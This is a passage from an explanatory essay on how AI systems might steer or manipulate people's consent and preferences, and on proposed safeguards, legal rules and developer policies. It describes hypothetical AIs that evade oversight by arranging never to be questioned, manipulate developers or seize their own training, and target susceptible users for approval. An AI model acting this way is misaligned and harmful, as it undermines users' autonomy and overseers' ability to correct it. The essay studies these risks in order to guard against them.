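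The proposed definitions also leave out the case that worries him most. Deception requires a false belief, but an AI can change what someone wants without causing one. The compatibilist's test compares the action with the person's wishes, so it fails if the AI changes those wishes first. Once the AI has turned Bob into a believer, he wants to watch conspiracy theories, and the definition doesn't specify whether it is these wishes or his earlier ones that count.

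One commenter proposed evolutionary fitness as a fixed standard. Under this standard, persuasion is counsel if it serves the listener's fitness, and manipulation if it harms the listener's fitness and serves the persuader's. This at least gives definite answers, but an assistant that followed it might classify advice about contraception as manipulation.

### Leaving the hard cases to people

Perhaps designers don't need an exact definition. Some commenters thought Byrnes had made too much of the borderline cases, because many cases are clear and people can judge the rest. One pointed out that people consent to having their minds changed when they go to a therapist or a life coach. Another replied that quite a few of them later feel manipulated. Consenting to therapy is a bet on the therapist's character and ability, and that consent doesn't cover everything the therapist might do.

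Another suggestion was to build an AI that follows instructions, tell it not to do anything you would call manipulation, and have it report anything you might object to. A critic argued that if this AI also wanted a world full of pink ponies, it would find something to say that you wouldn't call manipulation at the time, but would if you heard about the plan beforehand. The defender answered that you could veto anything you disliked, as long as the AI never lied when asked. The critic thought the AI could arrange for you never to ask, or for someone else to ask, or could change its own plans so that the honest answer sounded less worrying.

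The defender and the critic disagreed mainly about what the AI wants. The defender imagined one that sincerely wants to follow the instruction and uses all its intelligence to apply it, even in cases you hadn't thought of. The critic imagined one that treats your standards as an obstacle to getting ponies. If training reliably produced the first kind, a rough idea of manipulation might be enough. The second kind would keep looking for exceptions to even a very good definition.

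Byrnes also worries about a slower version of this problem. An AI could learn to recognise good and bad interactions from human judgement in general, and he expects many people who work on language models to see this as the obvious solution. But if the AI also has goals of its own, it could gradually change the culture those judgements come from. He isn't sure how serious this is, because the AI might notice the pattern and disapprove of it.

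He declines to say how far his argument applies to language models. These models have learned the ordinary idea of manipulation from a huge amount of human writing, so they probably classify clear cases about as well as most people. But training can still make them manipulate people. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to get thumbs-up ratings learned to pick out the few users who would reward harmful encouragement.

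### Does it matter who is listening?

Another commenter proposed a test for manipulation based on how much the outcome depends on the person being advised. A manipulative AI that wants pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each listener, even one who hates horses, but it will lead them all to the same conclusion. You can predict that conclusion just from knowing what the AI wants, whereas to predict where counsel will lead, you need to know what the person is like.

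The example of Ana's savings shows how one might measure this. Suppose again that she would agree under 95 per cent of framings if she wants the move and 20 per cent if she doesn't, and that her answers to different framings are independent. The assistant either uses whatever framing comes first or picks one it correctly predicts will work.

| How the assistant asks | Yes if she wants the move | Yes if she doesn't | Difference |
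|---|---|---|---|
| One framing, not picked for its effect | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| Best of five framings | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| Best of ten framings | 100% | 89% | 11 points |

As the assistant gets better at steering her, her answer depends less on what she wants. The measure doesn't involve free will, and it works better when the AI can predict people, because it can then estimate both columns.

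A doctor who tells every smoker to stop isn't manipulating them, and the commenter recognised that good advice should sometimes lead people to the same answer. An outcome can also depend on the person without the AI having counselled them. An AI might learn whether each person prefers pink ponies or magenta mermaids and then talk them into the other one. The outcome would depend on the person, but in the wrong way, so someone has to say which facts about a person should make a difference. For the deposit this is fairly easy, because Ana either needs her money this year or doesn't. It is much harder when the AI is advising her on what she should care about.

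### Why later approval settles little

Byrnes argues in a footnote that we can't avoid these difficulties by asking people afterwards whether they are glad about how the AI influenced them, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be happy about it. The influence therefore has to be judged beforehand.

Later approval does tell us something when nobody has selected for it. Suppose half of the changes an AI makes to people's preferences are good for them, and that people later approve of 90 in 100 good changes and 30 in 100 bad ones. Approval then raises the probability that a change was good from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose the AI picks changes that it expects people to approve of, so that they approve of 98 in 100 good changes and 95 in 100 bad ones. Approval now raises the probability only to

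0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent.

Regret is still a warning, because it lowers the probability to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 29 per cent. But only a few people express regret, and even fewer would do so with an AI that selected for approval more effectively.

Relying on people's judgement beforehand has the opposite problem, because an AI that needed advance approval for every change of mind could teach them very little. A man who hates the thought of exercise may be wrong about what he will come to enjoy, and people often can't assess an idea before they understand it. Two proposals try to use people's later judgement without trusting whatever the AI has led them to think.

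### Changes of mind that a person would trust

Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* asks which of our future opinions we have reason to trust. It builds on the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, according to which rational people trust their own later beliefs. If X is some claim, P₀ the probability you give it now and P₁ the probability you will give it later, then

P₀(X | P₁(X) = p) = p.

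In words, if you learned that you would later be 80 per cent sure of something, you should be 80 per cent sure now. It follows that your present belief equals the average of the later beliefs you expect:

P₀(X) = E₀[P₁(X)].

Suppose Ana is 60 per cent sure that the deposit suits her and plans to read the full terms tomorrow. She thinks reading them is equally likely to leave her 90 per cent sure or 30 per cent sure. The average is 60 per cent, so she satisfies the principle, and she has good reason to defer to whatever she thinks tomorrow.

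The principle has exceptions. You shouldn't defer to next year's opinion about what you had for lunch yesterday, because you will have forgotten, or to what you will think when you are drunk, dreaming or exhausted. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if it deserves this kind of deference, and he counts manipulation among the illegitimate changes. If Ana hears that everyone who talks to a certain salesman ends up 95 per cent sure that the deposit suits them, whether or not it does, she has a reason to avoid him but no reason to become 95 per cent sure now.

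An AI could apply the principle to its own future opinions, including those that people will give it through further training. This partly solves the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI stops deferring to people once it has nothing left to learn from them. If the AI foresees that its developers will conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But an AI that trusted all future training could manipulate its developers into approving of the manipulation, or seize control of the training and approve of itself. Demski therefore wants it to trust only feedback that it judges legitimate, so that feedback it expects to get through manipulation gives it no reason to think the manipulation is right.

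How the AI recognises legitimacy is crucial, and the formula alone isn't enough. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example satisfies it perfectly, yet the prosecutor has designed the whole investigation to get convictions. The judge's reasoning fails another of Demski's tests, that nobody should have aimed it at a particular conclusion. Demski lists dozens of such tests, including whether the reasoning survives attempts to disprove it, whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion, and whether other people have had a chance to object.

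Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complicated as human values, so that an AI would have to keep learning about it with people's help. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help to improve it. But he accepts that ruling out many methods of manipulation but missing a few could be catastrophic. He also warns against building an AI that searches for whatever people would most endorse, because it would probably find flaws in how they decide what to endorse. A commenter objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that starting from slightly different ones could lead to very different results.

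In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Demski suggested training for this by having a fast AI learn to predict the outcome of a slow process that people trust for revising beliefs, such as careful human deliberation. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a more useful word than "not manipulative", but he didn't see it as an exact definition or a goal he could build into a brain-like AI.

### Asking all of a person's possible selves

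Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mainly about how to get an AI to say honestly what it knows. In an appendix, they ask how an honest AI could avoid manipulating people even if they can't recognise manipulation and the AI never mentions it.

An AI's plans could be judged through a chain of your future selves. You can't evaluate the distant future, but with an honest AI you can judge whether you will be safe and fed tomorrow. So you pick the version of yourself tomorrow whose judgement you most trust, that version picks the next, and so on, until someone far along the chain understands enough to judge the AI's plans. The AI predicts this whole chain before it acts. The weakness is that somebody could alter the chain by changing your values in a conversation, and you may not notice this even though you can tell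 whether you have eaten.

The appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a ten-second advertisement chosen specially for you by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. Nothing in your thinking over those years looks wrong, to you or to anyone you ask. An AI that judged the advertisement by what you thought in the end would conclude that showing it to you was an excellent idea.

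But you could have seen many other advertisements instead, and beforehand you had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the versions of you who saw a different one would consider a life of making paperclips a bad outcome. The proposal is to let all these possible selves judge the result. It relies on subtle manipulation being rare by default, because it happens only when someone selects an action very carefully.

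A commenter on Byrnes's essay condenses the idea into a rule about actions. Let V(b, a) be how much you would like the result of action a if the AI had taken action b and you had become the person b leads to. Asking for later approval means choosing the action with the highest V(a, a), so that each result is judged by the person it produces. The alternative is to choose the action with the highest

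Σ w(b) V(b, a),

where the sum runs over every action b the AI could have taken, and the weights w(b) add up to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements, all with equal weight. The self who saw the marketer's choice scores the paperclip life at +100, and the other 999 score it at −1. The average is (100 − 999)/1000 ≈ −0.9, so the AI would rather show you an advertisement whose result scores zero.

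This rule doesn't require a definition of manipulation or of free will, and it uses the AI's predictions to guard against manipulation. Kumar's babysitter could follow it by considering what the child would say at every moment she might have asked, instead of only at the moment that suits her.

The results depend heavily on the weights, however. The commenter imagines that an AI can give you a series of experiences, each half as powerful as the last, which make you care more about either cats or dogs. Choosing them all to favour cats would move you a full unit in that direction. Your possible selves are spread evenly from one unit towards cats to one unit towards dogs, so on average they leave you where you started. But if there is only one powerful experience, which favours cats, giving equal weight to having it and not having it moves you half a unit towards cats. The rule doesn't explain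 why the weights should be equal.

Bob's case has the same difficulty. Averaging over possible selves protects people from a bad influence only when it is rare among the AI's options. If the AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, half of his possible selves are believers and the result may be a tie. If it has 99 different conspiracy videos and one nature documentary, and gives each the same weight, the believers' view prevails.

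*Eliciting latent knowledge* itself raises a version of this objection. Suppose people slowly and unnoticeably lose their minds when they breathe anything but normal air. The AI considers many possible atmospheres, finds that people go mad in most of them, and concludes that the mad people are right. Sanity is now the unusual result, as loving paperclips was before, and the rule can't tell the two apart. The paper proposes that the AI take special care with changes from familiar conditions that could cause trouble, even if nobody knows why they would. This helps with air, but it requires judging which conditions are normal, which is harder for what people read or whom they talk to.

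The AI would also have to work out what would have happened if other people, including a hostile marketer with his own AI, had acted differently. The authors don't know whether it could do this, and they regard the whole approach as a best guess that needs much more work. The commenter expects the approach to give very bad results with extremely capable systems if the chain contains only human beings, but thinks it might still be good enough in practice. The people in the chain could hand over to a properly aligned AI before systems become that capable, though somebody would have to build that AI first.

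## What could make consent hold up against a system that predicts people?

A procedure can protect consent even though nobody has yet defined manipulation precisely enough for an AI to follow the definition. For example, a hospital that requires a second signature doesn't have to decide whether the surgeon manipulated anyone. Most procedural safeguards against steering reduce the AI's control over how its question reaches the person.

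### Asking in three ways

Suppose Ana's assistant may lock up her savings only if she agrees under three wordings that it didn't choose. Someone independent of the company keeps a pool of wordings, and three are drawn at random after the assistant has fixed the terms of the deposit. If Ana would agree under a share p of the wordings, and her answers are independent, she agrees under all three with probability p³. That is 2.7 per cent for a person who would agree under 30 per cent of the wordings, and 86 per cent for one who would agree under 95 per cent.

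| Share of framings she would accept | AI picks the best of five | One random framing | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 80% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 95% | 99% | 86% |

The test also makes Ana's answer informative again. Suppose, as before, that 90 in 100 savers like her want the move. Those 90 would agree under 95 per cent of framings, and the other ten under 20 per cent. If Ana says yes to three random framings, the probability that she wants the move rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, compared with 93 per cent after one yes to the best of five.

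The test also turns away some people who want the deposit. Of the 90 savers who want it, about 13 will say no at least once, and so will nearly all of the ten who don't. More than half of the roughly 23 people turned away therefore wanted the deposit and now miss 600 euros of interest. Their answers waver, but that needn't mean anyone has swayed them. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment, people departed from their own usual answer up to 20 per cent of the time on the hardest cases, and someone who does so 20 per cent of the time passes a three-part test only half the time. Patients who are ill, tired or reading in a second language may waver more, so a strict test could take decisions away from people who already have little say.

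Accepting two yeses out of three nearly eliminates wrongful refusals for people who say yes 95 per cent of the time, but it lets through 22 per cent of those who say yes 30 per cent of the time. Requiring all three seems right for a decision that is hard to undo. That rule also needs a limit on retakes, because a person at 30 per cent who may try ten times has a 24 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the assistant could suggest another try.

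Who writes the pool of framings matters a great deal. If the assistant could fill it with framings it had marked as promising, and its forecasts were right 72 per cent of the time, a person who says yes to 30 per cent of framings would pass 14 per cent of the time instead of 3. Real answers also won't be fully independent, because Ana may say yes again to be consistent with her first answer. A company could avoid this by showing each customer one wording, chosen at random, and comparing how many accept each, although this wouldn't identify the people whose answers depend on the wording.

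Nobody could use the three-part test for everything. The testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and asking three times as many questions would presumably make that worse.

A more serious weakness is that the test measures how stable a view is, not where it came from. Suppose Ana would once have accepted the deposit under 30 per cent of framings, and six months of conversation with the assistant have raised this to 95 per cent. She would now pass the test 86 per cent of the time. Bob, whom an AI led to believe in conspiracy theories, would pass every time. The test may even encourage this kind of influence, because a system can still benefit from changing what people want when its choice of words no longer makes a difference.

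### An adviser with nothing to sell

Courts have long dealt with consent given under another person's influence. In the *Etridge* case of 2001, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a bank relying on a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts should make sure that a solicitor has explained the risks to her. The solicitor has to give her information that doesn't come from someone who wants her signature, but doesn't have to establish that her husband manipulated her.

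Ana could similarly ask a second AI about the deposit, from a company that earns no commission on it. It might ask whether she plans to buy a flat, which the first assistant had no reason to mention. But she would have to share her financial details with another company and spend time on a second conversation.

Independent advice is hard to secure. If two advisers are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, both would be wrong only one time in a hundred. But two products built on the same underlying model may well be wrong at the same time. The first assistant might also recommend the second. In *Etridge*, the judges allowed the wife's solicitor to act for the husband too in many cases, partly because a separate solicitor would cost more. A well-meaning adviser can also give bad advice. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, some people switched to a worse option even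 after talking to the neutral adviser.

### Keeping personal data out of the wording

A rule could let the assistant use Ana's data to decide what to propose, but not how to word the proposal. One program would read her bank statements and select the deposit, and another would write the message without access to the statements.

The experiments on political persuasion suggest that this would achieve little on average, since personalisation added only about half a percentage point. But the effect on a few people could still be large. If personal data raised agreement by 25 percentage points among the most susceptible 2 per cent and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be the same. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar to a small minority of simulated users.

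Those chatbots found their targets from clues in the conversation, however, so a ban on using stored data wouldn't have stopped them. The ban would also make assistants less helpful to everyone else. Ana has twice paid a withdrawal penalty by mistake, and the ban would keep an assistant from using that record to decide to put the penalty first when it writes to her.

### Rules made in advance

Ana could decide how the assistant may influence her before it has had much chance to do so. She might require it to state every penalty in the first sentence, never to bring up money after ten at night, and to tell her sister about any commitment above 5,000 euros. British gamblers already do something similar through GAMSTOP, which bars them from licensed betting sites for a period they choose, up to five years. They can't cancel the ban early.

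This is one of the few safeguards that could have helped Bob, because at the start he wanted never to see conspiracy theories. If he had made that a rule then, and the AI had to follow it whatever he said later, he would not have seen the first one.

The same rule would bind someone who had changed his mind for good reasons, such as a historian who now needs to study those theories. If people can revoke their rules at any time, the AI can talk them into doing so, but if they can't, they stay bound by earlier decisions even though they may now know better. One compromise is to let people change any rule but delay the change by a month. Ana also has to think of the right rules, and few people will. Most would accept a suggested set, and if the assistant's maker wrote it, the company would be choosing the limits on its own influence.

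### Time to change one's mind

Delay helps because many effects of persuasion fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about three fifths of the shift in people's political attitudes had disappeared a month after the conversation. If the assistant had to wait a month after Ana's yes before making the deposit, and couldn't discuss the deposit with her in the meantime, she would be less influenced by it when she made her final decision. But about two fifths of the effect would remain, and the interest rate might fall while she waited.

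A right to withdraw lets the first yes count but allows the person to undo it. EU law, for example, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online. This delays nobody, but it relies on people to act. Suppose 100 savers agree to a deposit, a week later only 50 still want it, and only 30% of each group gets round to acting. If savers have to cancel, 15 of the 50 who no longer want the deposit do so and 35 keep it. If they have to confirm instead, nobody gets an unwanted deposit, but 35 people who want one miss out.

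A predictive system could exploit the arrangement that lets people cancel by steering those least likely to do so. The arrangement that requires confirmation resists this better, because the assistant would have to keep Ana persuaded until she confirmed.

Some changes are hard or impossible to undo. Ruth can't withdraw her consent once the surgeon has removed her gallbladder, and a person can't easily return to the preferences she had before an AI changed them. When a choice can be reversed, the assistant can make reversing it easier by picking a more flexible product. A savings account with a month's notice pays less than a one-year deposit, but choosing it by mistake is far less serious because the money is available sooner.

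### Norms in place of answers

Under all of these safeguards, the decision still depends on Ana's answer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps her make hard choices without making them for her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others.

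They argue that current training already works partly like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are mostly judging whether the answers meet a standard, rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

Such norms would make steering Ana less profitable. If a good assistant must disclose its commission and put penalties first, the company can't escape these duties by getting her to say yes. But the norm against manipulating her must still define manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones.

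Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by the norms to negotiate them, and they don't think a majority should always prevail. Even if most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, for instance, copyright holders might deserve a veto. By the same reasoning, savers might deserve a veto over how banks' AI assistants may address them.

The steering argument also applies to the negotiation, though it is probably weaker there, because participants who argue in public, with rivals looking for tricks, are harder to steer than one person in a private chat. But the stakes are far higher, since whoever steers the negotiation influences every later conversation. The participants may also rely on AI advisers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that AI will help people negotiate. Where no real agreement exists, they would let systems follow norms that people would hypothetically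 agree to, which again raises the problem that nobody has actually consented.

### Limits on how preferences change

The three-part test fails when an AI changes what a person wants, and *Constructive Alignment* addresses that case. It proposes a cap on the AI's influence on preferences and four other conditions. The AI shouldn't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments. When people look back on what happened, they should endorse it. The AI shouldn't worsen factual errors that affect what people want, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

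The framework also separates the AI's actions from how it presents information and asks for input. Designers and institutions decide the presentation, while the AI learns only the actions. This is similar to not letting Ana's assistant choose the framing, although the AI may still consider how a given presentation will affect her.

Looking back offers Bob no protection, because the framework judges the outcome by the preferences he has at the end, and by then he is a believer. The caps therefore have to do most of the work. If Δ(t) is the distance at time t between a person's average predicted preferences with the AI and under the baseline used for comparison, the cap B on total influence requires that

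Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Taken literally, these formulas give odd results. If an AI tossed a coin to decide which of two opposing parties to make Bob a fanatic for, his average predicted preferences could stay the same, so Δ would be zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes instead of the averages would fix that. The sum also gives more weight to lasting changes that happen earlier. If a teacher gives a student a lasting love of music, say a change of size 1, that adds 1 to the total at every later step. If B is 100, the total passes the limit after 100 steps, although the teacher stopped long ago. An equally large change just before the end of the period adds only 1.

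The paper presents its mathematics as a sketch and leaves the limits and the baseline open. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention suits some people badly, such as addicts whose preferences were already becoming more harmful. The framework doesn't let an AI justify its influence just by getting a person to approve of it. But which influence it allows depends on the baseline, and whoever sets the baseline could use it to excuse a great deal of steering.

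### Choosing and drifting

A person can also agree to every step without really choosing where the steps lead. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, then promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It named a place in his town where he could sign the contract, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

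Ji uses a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a life-changing choice that can't easily be undone, knowing that it closes off another life. She converts when pressure moves her into a new outlook, and drifts when she arrives there through small steps without noticing that she has committed herself. In the illusion of opting, an AI makes conversion or drift look like a choice. This can happen even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure.

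The AI needn't say anything false. Ji also describes a student who picks computer science when AI seems to make the subject valuable. AI then takes over much of the simpler programming that beginners used to do. An adviser could have asked this student about the choice in three different ways, with a month's delay, and received a firm yes every time.

Ji proposes three duties for AI systems and the institutions that use them. They should admit when a prediction can't determine what a life would be worth to the person living it. They should fit their guidance to each person's circumstances, since someone with no savings and nobody else to ask would find it harder to recover from a mistake. And they should help people return to options that earlier advice closed off, by keeping records of the assumptions behind recommendations and offering second chances.

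These duties wouldn't stop an AI from steering people. The analysis also broadens the argument about steering, because an AI that influences which careers a person can imagine doesn't need to steer her answer to any particular question. Ji gives no test for whether a person chose something or drifted into it. The person's later satisfaction can't be the test, because a life she drifted into may turn out well. The third duty is the most practical because it applies after advice has failed, so nobody has to prove that the adviser manipulated anyone, though somebody would have to pay for the second chance.

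### Agreements worked out by the AI

Contractualists think an arrangement is justified if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Because real negotiation is slow, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems estimate its result. An AI could follow an established rule, imagine what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation. For new and important questions, it could bring real people together.

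In one version of the proposal, the AI chooses the method that maximises the expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C,

where each Δu is what one party gains from the arrangement and C is the cost of finding it. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. A deposit that gained Ana 9 and the bank 1 would score 9, while one that gained them 5 each would score 25. If either gained nothing, the score would be zero.

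C includes the trouble of asking people what they want, so the AI will ask only when the answer is worth that trouble, as in the off-switch game. If it can predict the answer well enough, it has no reason to ask.

Levine and colleagues tested several language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't reach. Models told to follow rules did badly on these cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves and used the same kind of reasoning to set the correct answers. The experiment shows that models can apply the method, but it doesn't show that the collaborator would have agreed. Even if a model guessed her answer correctly,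 she wouldn't have the final say over her file.

An AI that doesn't ask Ana can't steer her answer, but it can influence the simulated negotiation by deciding who takes part, what they know and how the proposal is described to them. Some digital twins reproduce the framing effect, so a simulated Ana may respond to wording as the real one does. An AI could try a hundred wordings on the simulated Ana, who wouldn't tire or complain.

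Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, but nobody has the definition needed to apply this requirement. They also suggest that a human committee could accept or reject the results of simulated bargaining, and developers could train systems on the results it accepts. This would be a real check as long as the AI didn't choose how to present those results to the committee.

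### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright, and has applied since February 2025. For the ban to cover a system, all of the following must be true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
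3. They lead someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour harmfully by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Someone who is merely tired or easily persuaded isn't clearly covered.

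The assistant's message to Ana would probably be legal under these provisions. Some savers would accept it only because of the order of its facts, so it may meet the third condition for them. But a true message with the penalty at the end might not count as a manipulative technique, and a year without easy access to one's savings is seldom a significant harm. According to the act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. However, under European Commission guidelines, authorities should consider how many people a practice affects and whether small harms accumulate, which could matter for an assistant with millions of users.

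The ban therefore protects people from harm more than it protects their consent. A system could get permission in a way that makes the permission worthless and still comply with Article 5, as long as it caused no significant harm. Other EU laws have lower thresholds, including the rules against unfair commercial practices and against deceptive design on online platforms.

Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities gained the power to impose these fines in August 2025, when many member states had not yet named the authorities responsible. No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 that year. The third condition may be hard to prove in a single case, because it concerns what a person would have decided without the manipulation. A company's own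 conditional predictions could be the best evidence of that.

### What developers promise

OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It also commits to letting people see the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in the products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. If Ana's bank had built her assistant on one of these models, it would not have been allowed to use the assistant to manipulate her, but it might not have had to tell her that it had instructed the assistant to recommend the bank's own deposits.

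OpenAI has also said it aims to help users make their own best decisions, which includes not steering them with an agenda. Its rules for agents contain two of the safeguards discussed above. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and prefer reversible approaches. Implicit agreement leaves plenty of room for prediction, since the agent has to infer what the user would accept.

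In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, reports that the revision added guidance on memory, personalisation and human agency. An assistant that knows its user well could do most to steer her in these areas.

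Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the users it is talking to. The constitution also includes a test that doesn't require defining manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

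Ana's assistant would have trouble passing this test. It would have to add a line such as "I mentioned the interest first because that makes you more likely to agree", and she would probably reread the penalty. But the test only detects influence that the AI knows about. If training on users' approval has made a model favour agreeable wording, it may be unaware of this and sincerely believe it has nothing to disclose.

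Published rules describe what a company wants from its models, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A model can also influence people a lot while staying honest. In Anthropic's trial, Claude had instructions to stay honest, and the analysts still mostly sided with it.
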